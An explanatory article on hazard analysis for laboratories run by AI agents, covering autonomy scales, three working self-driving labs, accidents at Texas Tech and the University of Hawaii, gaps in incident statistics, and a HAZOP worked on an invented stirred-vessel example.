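# Hazard analysis for laboratories run by AI agents

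## What an AI-run laboratory does, and how its hazards differ

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, machines run them, and the results inform the next choice. Such laboratories now work on batteries, dyes, proteins and DNA. Hazard analysis is a much older practice from the chemical industry. Before a plant starts up, a team goes through it part by part, asks how it could hurt people or destroy equipment, and decides which protections it needs. Self-driving laboratories are an unusual subject for this practice because they can handle the same flammable, toxic and heat-releasing substances as other laboratories, but often at night with nobody in the room, and an AI system may choose what to mix next.

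The idea of a self-driving laboratory predates today's AI. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, date the first published system for optimizing chemical reactions to 1988. It used a robot arm and a spectrophotometer to tune a reaction by adjusting the amount of one reagent and the reaction time. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the modern design to Eve, a 2015 drug-screening robot that King helped build. King considers automation self-driving only when the feedback loop includes selecting and interpreting experiments, so a robot that fills 384 wells from a list, however quickly, does not qualify.

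### The cycle, and who decides

In these laboratories, people or machines design an experiment, make the sample, test it with instruments and analyse the measurements, then use the analysis to design the next experiment. Machines took over making and testing first. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) says that the step from analysis back to design has been harder to automate and usually still needs a human in every round.

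Under fixed automation, a researcher writes the protocol and the machines repeat it. A person has listed every condition the equipment will meet, and so could have checked each one. This changes with an optimizer, which is any procedure that picks experiments to improve a stated objective. Tobias and Wahab distinguish between setting the search space (which variables may change, and how far) and selecting individual experiments within it. With a conventional optimizer, the researcher sets the search space and the software selects the experiments.

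The usual software for this uses Bayesian optimization, a way of finding good settings with few experiments. The software fits a statistical model to the results so far, which gives a predicted result μ(*x*) and an uncertainty σ(*x*) for every untried setting *x*. It then scores each setting and picks the highest score. One common rule adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction, μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*), so a setting can win because its predicted result is high or because nearby experiments have left its result uncertain. A larger κ makes the search favor settings with more uncertain results. The laboratory runs the chosen experiment, and the software updates the model with the result and scores the settings again. In 2020 a mobile robot whose software contained no chemical theory searched in roughly this way for catalysts that make hydrogen from water, and completed 688 experiments in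 eight days.

An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that plans and issues actions through tools and instruments. It can take over decisions that an optimizer does not make, such as what a strange spectrum means or whether a sample failed. At the University of Toronto, Liu and colleagues put an agent in charge of the measurements in a campaign. A campaign is a series of experiments run towards one objective under one set of approved limits. The agent drafted the limits (objective, instrument method, number of injections, permitted wells), and once a researcher had approved them, it could make each measurement without further approval. In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, nearly eight and a half hours, it submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

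| Step | Fixed automation | Bayesian optimizer | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal and limits | Researcher | Researcher | Researcher, sometimes from the agent's draft |
| Design | Researcher, in advance | Software, inside a fixed search space | Agent, which may also propose new reagents or steps |
| Make | Machines follow a script | Machines follow the same script with new settings | Machines follow instructions that the agent may have written |
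| Test | Instruments, by a set method | Instruments, by a set method | Instruments, on samples that the agent may choose |
| Analyse | Researcher, after the run | Software turns each result into a score | Agent interprets results and flags failures |

The right-hand column can make the language model's contribution look larger than it is. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that schedulers, calibrated instruments and error-handling routines supply much of the autonomy, and the model inherits their requirements. It presumably inherits their failures as well, since a tube can block whether a person or a model ordered the transfer.

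Several scales rank laboratories by autonomy, and they can rate the same laboratory differently. Tobias and Wahab describe five levels. At level 1, machines help with single tasks. At level 3, where they place most current systems, the laboratory runs whole cycles and needs people only for anomalies. A level 4 system also revises the hypotheses it started with. At level 5, which they thought no system had reached in 2025, a person sets a broad goal and the system does the rest. They rate A-Lab, a materials laboratory at Berkeley, at level 4. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) rates it at level 5, and calls that much autonomy an unacceptable operational risk for national facilities that many users share.

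For hazard analysis, the points where work cannot continue until a person acts matter more than the system's label. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) bases its scale on these points, ranking a system by the outermost loop it can reliably close with no mandatory human step. Each mandatory step also gives someone a chance to notice that something is wrong.

### Three working laboratories

A-Lab mixes powders, bakes them in furnaces, examines the products with X-rays and tests some of them as battery materials. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the laboratory iterates roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. People set the direction of the research and refine the machines. The line halts when a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. If this happens at night, a graduate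 student gets a message, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. People also check the science. A 2023 *Nature* paper from A-Lab needed a correction after outside researchers asked whether its materials were new and whether the data supported its claims.

The second system connected OpenAI's model GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory owned by the company Ginkgo Bioworks. OpenAI describes a cloud laboratory as an automated wet laboratory that users run remotely through software. The task was to cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-up cells instead of living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds over six months in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of reactions, software checked that the equipment could execute each design, robots ran the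 plates, and the data went back to the model. The laboratory tested 29,527 different mixtures by the paper's count (OpenAI's announcement gives more than 36,000). The cost per gram of protein fell to $422, compared with a previous best of $698.

Ginkgo's staff prepared the reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. When early results varied too much, people diluted some stock solutions and reformulated others so that the dispensers could handle them. GPT-5 chose freely from a list of reagents, and people decided when to add to it. When the model kept suggesting reagents that were not on the list, the team had it rank them, then bought and added those that were commercially available.

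AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* on 4 November 2026, turns requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments. The preprint by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, describes six agents. Four of them plan the work: they design procedures, search the literature, keep track of reagents and propose improvements. A fifth writes the instrument code, and the sixth schedules it, runs it and validates the results. During one test, the code-writing agent found that its own program was missing a transfer, which would have sent empty wells through the heater and the detector. In the largest demonstration, AutoDNA stored data in DNA and read it back correctly after 11,382 hardware operations, a figure from the Chinese news report by 江 (2026), *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*.

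According to *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026), people still built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, restocked supplies, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, told *Nature* that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorization and the ability to monitor and pause experiments.

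The phrase "closed loop" therefore covers less than it seems to. *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, by Canty, Bennett and colleagues, notes in passing that the phrase often leaves out restocking and maintenance. People still enter these laboratories, sometimes because something has just broken.

The two biological systems also look safer because they work with small volumes. The GPT-5 reactions had a volume of 20 microlitres, less than a drop. At that size, heat passes into the plastic almost as fast as the reaction produces it. In a litre of a strongly heat-releasing mixture, heat builds up because the volume that produces it grows faster than the surface that loses it. Experience with well plates is therefore a poor guide to the hazards of running a stirred reactor unattended.

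### The safety work nobody writes down

Laboratory safety rules assume that a competent person is present. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, gives the example of a trained chemist who recognizes the signs of a coming runaway and acts in time. In a runaway, a reaction's own heat speeds it up faster than the cooling can compensate. Written procedures leave out most of what that chemist does. Chemists smell unexpected solvent and look for the loose joint. They hear a stirrer strain as a mixture thickens. *Camera-enabled techniques for organic synthesis* notes that much routine bench work depends on sight, from reading a colour change to finding the boundary between two liquids. When a quantity looks ten times too large, chemists check the protocol before adding anything. Sometimes they stop an experiment just because they feel uneasy, even if that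 wastes an afternoon.

A machine does none of this unless somebody has fitted a sensor, set a threshold and specified what happens next. As A-Lab's overnight halts show, a jammed rack is easy to detect because the next movement fails and the line stops. A slow leak or a warming flask doesn't block any movement, so the line keeps running. *PREVENT* (2025), a study of mobile laboratory robots, reports that the robots' usual distance and force sensors miss stray vials, contaminated gloves and small spills, and that a robot may drop a vial without detecting it. Fox and Martens (2026), in *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, find that automated systems are similarly brittle when faced with clogs, precipitates and contamination, which experienced technicians handle routinely. Adding an AI model that interprets images only partly helps. *Chemist Eye*, a monitoring system that uses one,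 moved robots close to a possible fire when its instructions gave too little context.

Automation also has safety advantages. An explosion in an empty room injures nobody, and *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) credits enclosures and automatic cut-offs with reducing people's exposure to dangerous substances. The paper adds that such systems still depend on people for setup, supervision and frequent intervention, so some of the risk remains.

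### Hazard, risk and an example vessel

The following invented example illustrates the vocabulary, and its figures describe no real reaction. A small stirred vessel holds reagent A. The vessel is surrounded by a jacket, a second wall with coolant flowing through the gap. A pump doses reagent B into the vessel, where A and B react and give off heat. The operating limit is 80 °C. At 120 °C the mixture starts to decompose, which releases more heat. An agent chooses the temperature, feed rate and concentration, with the objective of raising the yield.

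The temperature *T* of the mixture follows from a balance between heat produced and heat removed:

*C* · d*T*/d*t* = *Q* − *UA*(*T* − *T*ⱼ)

Here *C* is the heat needed to warm the contents by one degree, *Q* is the rate at which the reaction produces heat, *T*ⱼ is the jacket temperature, and *UA* (a single quantity, unrelated to reagent A) measures how easily heat crosses the wall. As the mixture warms, cooling increases linearly but reaction rates tend to increase almost exponentially, which makes a runaway possible. All three of the agent's settings affect *Q*.

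A hazard is a condition or property that can cause harm. Here it is the chemical energy in the mixture, which is present even when nothing goes wrong. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. An initiating event is the failure or error that starts an accident, such as the coolant no longer flowing or the agent requesting a feed rate ten times too high. A safeguard is anything that interrupts the sequence of events or limits the damage, such as a switch that cuts off the dosing pump when the vessel gets too hot, or a shield in front of the glass. The chemist who would have smelled something odd was also a safeguard, though few safety reviews would have listed one. Handing the vessel to an agent removes that safeguard and adds a new source of initiating events.

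Running experiments faster raises the likelihood of an accident in any given year. If one experiment in 100,000 of a certain kind ends in a fire, a chemist who runs 500 a year would have one fire every 200 years, on average. At A-Lab's hundredfold pace, there would be one every two years, even with the same equipment and the same care over each experiment.

These terms describe accidents, harm that nobody intended. Misuse, in which a person sets out to make something dangerous, needs different protections. James Zou drew this distinction in a commentary on AutoDNA that Turner quotes. AutoDNA's software runs the generated instrument code in a simulation before the real machines execute it, which may catch an attempt to measure a sample that is not yet in the instrument. But a hardware simulation cannot determine whether anyone should run the experiment at all. Screening for misuse, in turn,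 can miss accidents. A filter for forbidden products would pass every setting of the example vessel, including one that takes it to 120 °C, because the agent is pursuing a legitimate yield.

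## Recorded incidents in automated and conventional laboratories

There are few published accounts of incidents in self-driving laboratories, and most involve broken or jammed equipment. Conventional laboratories have a longer and much worse record, and investigators have reconstructed some of their accidents in detail. These accidents are relevant to automated work because an optimizer or an agent can make the same decisions that led to them, such as preparing one large batch, raising a concentration or leaving a run overnight.

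### Automated laboratories

The best-documented damage comes from the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia. A robot arm there carries vials between devices, including one that weighs out powder behind a software-controlled glass door. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues) reports that this door has broken more than once because a programmer forgot the command to open it. Jason Hein is a co-author, so the account is close to first-hand, but it takes up only part of a footnote and gives no dates, costs or number of breakages.

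The same footnote describes a hypothetical collision between two vials. If a script left out the step in which the arm collects a finished vial, that vial would stay in the dosing device and the next one would strike it. A Hein Lab researcher who tried RABIT, the checking software the team built for the laboratory, mentioned informally that they had actually driven the arm into nearby equipment.

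A faulty script can do this damage while every device works as its maker intended. The arm goes where the script sends it, even if the script hasn't opened the door. Manufacturers build limits into individual devices, such as a maximum temperature for a hotplate, but those limits don't cover interactions between devices. Wattoo and colleagues expect more scripting errors in research than in large factories, because a self-driving laboratory is always a prototype and its scripts keep changing. People made the mistakes at the Hein Lab, but language models that write instrument code can also leave out a line. AutoDNA's code-writing agent omitted a transfer, then found the error itself.

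When Wattoo and colleagues visited the Berlinguette Lab, at the same university, the staff were concerned about the safety of people and expensive equipment and said the laboratory needed additional safety measures. They had previously used sensors for this purpose but stopped because of the possibility of frequent false alarms and malfunction. The paper doesn't describe the sensors, give the number of false alarms, or report any accident after the lab stopped using them.

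Their decision is easy to understand. *PREVENT*, the study of mobile laboratory robots, notes that a false alarm can halt a workflow until a researcher comes to restart it, which defeats the purpose of automating it. A chemist at the bench can dismiss a false alarm in seconds, but overnight someone has to wake up and deal with it, or the rest of the night's experiments are lost. People are therefore probably most tempted to remove an oversensitive sensor where nobody is present to notice the hazards it would detect.

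A-Lab's overnight halts, which a graduate student tries to fix through the cameras, are the most ordinary kind of incident. Sisson doesn't say how often they happen and mentions no injuries. The line stops, as it should, but the difficulty is deciding whether it is safe to restart when the person deciding can't touch or smell anything. In the laboratory's early days, the team also had to rig a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it. Its designer presumably assumed that a person would be standing beside the machine when it started.

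None of these accounts describes an injury, a fire or a toxic release in a laboratory where an AI agent had chosen the experiment. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), a perspective article, likewise refers to accidents as potential, ranging from near misses to catastrophic failures. *PREVENT* had to use staged hazards to test its detection system, so its results show what a robot can detect but not how often spills occur in practice.

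Robots do injure people in other workplaces. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) searched severe injury reports from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and found 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of these accidents, which mostly resulted in amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23, which mainly resulted in broken legs and feet. The study covered industrial robots, which are often heavier and faster than laboratory bench arms, so its numbers don't apply to laboratories. It does show that robot injuries can be found when there are collected reports to search.

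### Texas Tech, 2010

A graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers on 7 January 2010, when an explosive he was stirring in a mortar detonated. The blast also burned his hands and face and injured an eye. The fullest account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion*, published in October 2011. The Board is a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue regulations or fines.

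The student's research group made new explosive compounds to study how to detect them. The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams per batch but had told only some of the students, and only by word of mouth. None of the students the Board interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should work with "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams.

In the month before the accident, the student and a first-year colleague made a nickel hydrazine perchlorate compound in batches of 50 to 300 milligrams. They then needed to measure its properties, which used up material. For example, the drop-hammer test, which measures how easily a sample explodes when a weight falls on it, used 15 to 20 milligrams per drop. The students would have needed several batches and worried that these would differ, so they decided to make about 10 grams at once. This was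 more than 30 times their largest batch so far and 100 times the professors' limit. They didn't ask anyone first, and no written rule required them to.

In the students' experience, wetting a small sample with water or hexane kept it from catching fire or exploding when struck. They assumed that a larger amount would behave the same way, and nobody carried out a hazard evaluation to check. The new batch came out in clumps. The senior student put about half of it in a mortar, added hexane, broke up the clumps gently with a pestle, took off his goggles and walked away. He then came back without the goggles to stir it once more, and it detonated.

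The students scaled up for a good scientific reason, since a single batch gives more consistent measurements than several. An agent told to characterize a compound reliably could reach the same conclusion. The students also treated the amount as a matter of convenience, although the amount of an explosive largely determines how severe an accident is. After the accident, a safety board for the whole research program set a maximum of 500 milligrams, based on US Navy guidelines under which that amount could injure someone but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors set a limit of 50 milligrams for their own laboratories.

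Before the 2010 accident, another student in the group had mixed up units of measurement and made 30 grams of a known explosive. The professor learned of it only when he asked about the amount at a group meeting, and he immediately divided the material into smaller portions. The student who later lost his fingers was already a member of the laboratory and saw this happen, but nobody reported it outside the research groups. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, formally communicating that near miss might have made the later accident less likely.

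The Board also compared the case with industrial practice. Chemical plants use management of change, which requires a hazard review of any change to a process, its equipment or its limits before the change takes effect. The Board found no guidelines for doing this in a research laboratory, where experiments change all the time.

### Hawaii, 2016

The explosion at the University of Hawaii on 16 March 2016 also followed a scale-up, but a slower one that took several months and was supervised weekly. A postdoctoral researcher lost an arm. UCLA's *Craig Merlic leads UCCLS safety investigation at University of Hawai’i (UH)* puts the damage to the laboratory at about $800,000. The university hired outside investigators, whose findings are in the UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016).

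The laboratory grew bacteria that live on hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide and turn them into a raw material for plastics. Its existing equipment fed the three gases from separate cylinders and mixed them only briefly on the way to the culture. The researcher joined in October 2015 to develop a closed system that would waste less gas. The original plan had a separate line for the oxygen, but some time after she arrived, the team decided to mix all three gases in advance in one 50-litre tank, sized to feed a dense culture for three days.

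In notes for a meeting that October, she wrote that several papers recommended keeping oxygen below about 4 to 7 percent to avoid an explosive mixture, and asked whether higher levels that were safe on a small scale would remain safe on a larger one. The investigators found no answer to her questions, and she raised no further safety concerns in her later notes or laboratory notebooks. The professor had also shown concern for safety, asking her about it in a written interview before hiring her.

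According to its instructions, the tank was for dry air only and was not to be used with flammable gases. A technician who replaced some of its seals assumed that it would hold air, and later said he would have refused the work if he had known about the hydrogen. The tank was already in the laboratory when a university safety inspector visited in January 2016. The inspector's checklist covered matters such as chemical storage and training records, and, according to a companion report by the UC Center for Laboratory Safety, the inspector noted only problems with documentation.

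The researcher filled the tank 11 times in six weeks. Every filling was in the explosive range. The investigators took these figures from her notebooks:

| Experiment | Pressure at each filling (psi above atmospheric) | Share of oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 February | 37 | 27% |
| 8–12 February | 69 | 20% |
| 22 February–4 March | 68, 66, 90 | 21%, 28%, 32% |
| 7–11 March | 80, 81, 99 | 21%, 28%, 27% |
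| 14–16 March | 60, 80, 117 | 21%, 38%, not measured |

The bacteria needed more oxygen as they multiplied, so in each of the last three experiments the researcher raised its share after the first filling, and the pressure also rose. She and the professor reviewed the results every week to improve the culture's growth. This was an optimization campaign carried out by hand, with one approved limit, the tank's pressure rating of 140 psi. They considered the process safe because they stayed well below that limit, but the rating covers only how much gas can be put into the tank and gives no protection if the gas explodes inside.

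Two warnings preceded the accident. Some weeks earlier, the researcher told the professor that she had received electric shocks from the tank and from a smaller pressure vessel. Neither was grounded. On 15 March, she pressed the button of the digital gauge on the small vessel and heard a crack. The gas inside had ignited and singed the culture dishes. The professor strongly advised her not to use that vessel again, but investigators later found it back in the incubator, pressurized and full of cultures. The large tank had the same model of gauge and stayed in service. At its last filling, it held roughly 30 to 40 times as much gas as the small vessel did at its usual pressure. When she pressed the button on the tank's gauge on 16 March, the tank exploded. The investigators concluded that static electricity had most likely discharged through the gauge.

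The experiments had run for days at a time, unattended after working hours, while a flow controller fed gas to the culture. The explosion happened during manual work, when the researcher was about to reconnect a freshly filled tank. An explosion at midnight would have wrecked the same rooms but might have hurt nobody. People still do the restocking in most self-driving laboratories, and automating an experiment while leaving the refilling to them removes less of the danger than the hours of unattended running suggest.

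### Failures with nobody watching

*The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) describes several laboratory freezer failures that did damage because no one was there to notice them. At the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, the system that refilled a cold store with liquid nitrogen failed over Christmas 2023. Nobody noticed for five days, and the institute lost about 47,100 samples. At Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, a janitor flipped a circuit breaker to silence an annoying alarm and destroyed 25 years of cell research.

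Neither case involved a chemical reaction or a robot, and *The price of a lab accident*, a trade-press article, gives each only a sentence or so. Still, both are good examples of how unattended equipment fails. In Sweden, nobody who could act on the problem learned of it. At Rensselaer the alarm worked, but the person who heard it didn't know what it was for and wanted it to stop. The Berlinguette Lab's staff had better reasons for giving up their sensors, but their alarms also caused more trouble day to day than the events they were meant to catch.

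At Stanford University, an electric arc in the damaged power cord of a hot plate started a fire inside a fume hood, the ventilated enclosure in which chemists do hazardous work. The building's smoke detection system alerted security staff, everyone left, and no one was injured. Nobody knows how the cord was damaged. An AI agent running the hot plate would have had readings of the temperature and perhaps the stirring speed, which are unlikely to reveal a damaged cord. A smoke detector can detect such a fire even if nobody anticipated the fault that caused it.

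### Why there is no accident rate

The incident count that writers on laboratory safety quote most often comes from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's Texas Tech study. The Board wrote that it had gathered preliminary information on 120 incidents at university laboratories since 2001. *Addressing Safety and Risk Mitigation in Academic Laboratories* (Gasparotto, Grainca and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly gives the period as 2001 to 2018. The trade magazine ISHN had already reported the number in October 2011, in its news item *CSB releases new university lab safety video*, so the count covers just under 11 years, or about one incident a month.

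Calculating a rate also requires a measure of how much laboratory work people did in those years. The Board mentions more than 110,000 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in academic laboratories, which would give about one incident per 10,000 researchers per year. That rate is close to meaningless because the 110,000 leaves out undergraduates and staff and doesn't show who worked with anything dangerous, and the 120 incidents are only those that came to the Board's attention. Gasparotto and colleagues cite statistics in which more than 25 percent of laboratory personnel had had accidents or injuries that went unreported. Many of those were presumably small cuts and burns, but nobody knows how many were near misses like the one with 30 grams at Texas Tech.

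The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Laboratory Incidents*, prepared in August 2018, lists 261 incidents from 2001 onwards, with 10 deaths and 489 injuries. They include incidents at high schools, companies, a museum and two churches, and only one of the deaths was at a university. The list has 44 entries for 2007, five for 2009 and none for 2003. Laboratories can't have become that much safer between 2007 and 2009, so the drop probably reflects how the Board heard about accidents. The Board drew partly on news reports, did not verify every entry, and warns that it may have missed some incidents. In September 2026 its *Laboratory Safety* page still offered this list and nothing more recent.

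Counts from other countries are also hard to use. Caixin Global's *Most University Lab Accidents in China Caused by Human Error, Study Finds* (2022) describes a study that found at least 110 accidents at Chinese universities from 2001 to 2018, with 10 deaths. The study relied on public reports, so its count leaves out any accidents that were not publicly reported. Buntz says the Board's Texas Tech report found that accidents are 10 to 50 times as frequent in academic laboratories as in the chemical industry. The report contains no such comparison, and the Board's count could not have supported one.

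Incident records are incomplete partly because some laboratories do not have to report. In 2011 the Board wrote that the United States had no nationwide system for tracking laboratory incidents and near misses. Undark's *Warning* (2016) found that this was still true of academic laboratories five years later, and that some states exempt public universities from reporting workplace injuries. Texas had not extended workplace safety regulations to the staff of public universities at the time of the Texas Tech explosion. If a robot arm had broken a student's hand there, the injury might never have reached the OSHA files in which researchers found the 77 industrial accidents. The broken doors at the Hein Lab hurt nobody and released nothing, so most injury-reporting schemes would probably not cover them. They are publicly known because the laboratory's collaborators mentioned them in a paper about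 software.

Scaling up experiments without review has maimed people, and small omissions in scripts have broken equipment. The recorded incidents are not enough to determine whether self-driving laboratories are safer or more dangerous than ordinary ones. No serious accident is known to have occurred in an agent-run laboratory, but this is weak evidence about the risk.

A record without fires shows little about safety unless it covers a very large number of experiments. If each experiment has a probability *p* of ending in a fire, the chance of running *n* experiments without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*p*. To show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below one fire in 100,000 experiments, the rate in the earlier example of the chemist who runs 500 a year, a laboratory would need about 300,000 experiments without a fire. At a hundred times that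 chemist's pace, this would take six years, and the laboratory would have to record every fire and keep to the same kind of chemistry throughout. Self-driving laboratories change their chemistry far more often than that, so their operators have to look for hazards before an experiment runs.

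## Finding dangerous deviations: the hazard and operability study

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is the chemical industry's most common method of looking for hazards in advance. A team goes through a design on paper, states what each part should do, and asks in a fixed order how the part could deviate from that. For example, a pump might deliver too much liquid, or none. For each deviation, the team works out the possible causes, the consequences and what would prevent them.

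HAZOP grew out of problems with new plants at the British company ICI in the 1960s. ICI was building much larger plants than before. One took about three years to reach full capacity, and the company abandoned another within six months of starting it up (Crawley, 2018, *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow*). The word "operability" covers problems of this kind, which may hurt nobody but stop a plant from working. In 1964 ICI borrowed a technique for questioning each step of a job and used it on the design of a new phenol plant. According to SCI's *Safety first* (2016), three people met three days a week for four months, or about 50 days in total.

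ICI's tutors first taught the method to outsiders in 1974, shortly after an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. HAZOP began earlier and spread in the 1970s, although *Experimental methods in chemical engineering* (2022), by Mocellin, De Tommaso and colleagues, dates its origin to that decade. The paper traces the Flixborough disaster to a modification, a pipe installed to bypass a cracked vessel. No mechanical engineer checked that the pipe could withstand the pressure. It leaked, and the vapour exploded. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) later made HAZOP an international standard, IEC 61882, whose second edition is *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016).

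### How a study works

The team first divides the process into nodes, sections small enough that the team can say exactly what each one is for. The example vessel might have four nodes: the line that feeds reagent B, the stirred vessel, the cooling jacket, and the path that carries the agent's commands to the instruments. The command path can be a node because IEC allows a team to examine a procedure step or a control system signal in the same way as a pipe.

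For each node, the team writes down the design intent, which is what the node should do. The vessel's intent could be to keep the mixture stirred and at 60 °C while the pump adds 1 mole of B per litre of mixture at a steady rate over two hours. The team needs this much detail because it recognizes deviations by comparing them with the intent.

The team then combines each parameter, such as flow, temperature, stirring or composition, with a list of guidewords. IEC gives seven basic ones. "No", "more" and "less" are self-explanatory. "As well as" means that something extra happens, such as water entering with the reagent, and "part of" means that something is missing. "Reverse" could describe liquid running back from the vessel into the reagent bottle. "Other than" means a complete substitution, such as the wrong reagent. Four more guidewords, "early", "late", "before" and "after", concern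 time and order.

Eleven guidewords, eight parameters and four nodes give 352 combinations. Some make no sense, such as "reverse temperature", and the study leader normally removes them beforehand. According to Crawley, teams in the 1980s tended to go through every combination anyway, and many leaders just recited them, which did little to start a discussion. Crawley suggests asking what would happen if a particular pump tripped or valve closed, and then what else could cut off the flow.

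For each deviation that could really happen, the team records the cause, the consequence, the existing safeguards and any action needed. Mocellin and colleagues advise judging the consequence as if the existing safeguards were absent. Otherwise a team might write "no serious effect" next to a deviation that would start a fire if a single switch failed, and the record would not show how much depends on that switch.

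Even a careful team can miss problems. Crawley describes a refrigeration system with a drain valve whose spring was so strong that the oil could never push the valve open. The HAZOP team didn't notice because the drawing showed only a symbol for the valve, not its type. Mocellin and colleagues add that HAZOP deals poorly with several deviations at once, and that its formal structure can make people wrongly believe they have covered everything.

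### Analysing a procedure

ICI developed HAZOP for large plants that run continuously, where each pipe and vessel should stay in the same condition for months. Most laboratory chemistry happens in batches. Somebody fills the vessel, heats it, adds a reagent, waits, cools it and empties it, and the right temperature at one step may be wrong at the next. Crawley says each step therefore needs its own parameters and guidewords, and that teams missed some possible outcomes when they treated batches like continuous processes.

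In the procedural form of HAZOP, the nodes are steps. For the example vessel, the steps might be adding A, starting the stirrer, heating to 60 °C, starting the feed, stopping the feed, waiting, cooling and emptying. The team uses the guideword "before" to ask what happens if the feed starts before the stirrer. B may then gather in a layer, and when the stirrer starts, much of it reacts at once. Until then, the flow and temperature could have been as intended. *An automated system for batch hazard and operability studies* likewise notes that hazards in batch plants can arise from departures from the procedure as well as from changes in process variables.

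This form suits self-driving laboratories because the script that runs an experiment is a procedure. The guideword "no", applied to a step, describes both the forgotten command to open the glass door at the Hein Lab and the transfer that AutoDNA's code-writing agent left out.

A step-by-step study can also show that following the procedure correctly is dangerous. Crawley's team revised its HAZOP guide after a fatal accident in a batch process, in which a written procedure set the rate and order of chemical additions. For the new edition, published in 2015, they demonstrated HAZOP on a procedure and unexpectedly found that it was dangerous as originally written. An agent may write a new procedure for every experiment, so faults in the procedure deserve at least as much attention as skipped steps.

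### Fitting the method to a small laboratory

Few laboratories have time for a full industrial HAZOP. Mocellin and colleagues estimate that a study with dozens of revisions could take several hundred hours of meetings and technicians' time, and a European doctorate lasts only about three years. Researchers also change reagents and conditions so often that it is unclear which changes should go to a review committee, so they recommend a less demanding method for these frequent changes.

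After the Texas Tech explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that industrial standards for evaluating hazards did not transfer to academic laboratories, and asked the American Chemical Society for guidance suited to them. The society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories* (2015) offers five lighter tools. One is what-if analysis, in which people ask open questions such as what would happen if the power failed. In *Lab-scale process safety management*, Langerman (2009) says chemists seem to accept this approach readily, though it may be less thorough than HAZOP.

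Some small set-ups do justify a HAZOP. Gasparotto and colleagues did one for a laboratory reactor that turns carbon monoxide and hydrogen into hydrocarbons. They divided the set-up into only four nodes: mixing, reaction, separation and analysis. Before applying the guidewords, they made an interaction matrix, a grid showing which chemicals and materials are dangerous together. This is a sensible addition for laboratories, where a new reagent can create a hazard without a change to the equipment.

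The study found five high-risk deviations with no dedicated safeguard, including excess flow during mixing, overheating in the reactor and a power failure. Human error could cause three of the five, and the laboratory had relied on operators to follow the procedure and use their experience. The team proposed automatic protection, such as a switch that cuts power to the furnace when the reactor gets too hot. It also proposed redundant pressure measurement, because the gauges had failed repeatedly and a false reading could lead the operator to make the wrong adjustment. A false reading could mislead an agent in the same way.

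*Improving the Safety in Academic Research Laboratories* (Gasparotto, 2023), which began as a master's thesis, warns that research set-ups often lack up-to-date drawings and may contain second-hand parts with no record of their materials. A team working from poor information may define the wrong nodes or overlook deviations. Gasparotto advises assuming the worst case where something is unknown.

The most detailed guidance for laboratories comes from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an American industry organization. Its *Handbook for Process Safety in Laboratories and Pilot Plants* (2023) notes that laboratories may use an apparatus for only weeks or months. The chapter *Hazard Identification and Risk Analysis (HIRA) in the LAPP* (laboratories and pilot plants) recommends repeating the hazard analysis several times during a project. A laboratory decides which experiments need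 a hazard analysis by comparing their chemicals, operating conditions and equipment with thresholds it set in advance. It can then analyze a reaction that releases a lot of heat and skip a dilute salt solution.

In a talk, Vaughen (2023) listed changes in concentration, temperature and pressure among those a laboratory has to manage. An optimizer may change all three in every experiment.

### Part of a study for the example vessel

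The following table shows part of a HAZOP for the example vessel. The intended conditions are 60 °C and 1 mole of B per litre. At the start of the study, the only automatic safeguard is a switch that stops the dosing pump when the mixture passes 80 °C.

| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence without safeguards | Existing safeguard | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stirring | Motor fails or paddle comes loose | B collects unmixed, then reacts all at once when stirring resumes | None that helps: the temperature can stay normal while B collects | Stop the feed when the stirrer stops; require a person to restart it |
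| More feed | Agent requests ten times the rate, or pump is faulty | Reaction produces heat faster than the jacket removes it | Switch stops the pump, but B already in the vessel keeps reacting | Fit a pump that cannot exceed the highest rate analysed |
| No coolant flow | Coolant pump fails or hose kinks | Mixture heats up; how far depends on how much B has not reacted | Same switch, with the same weakness | Stop the feed as soon as the coolant stops; limit unreacted B |
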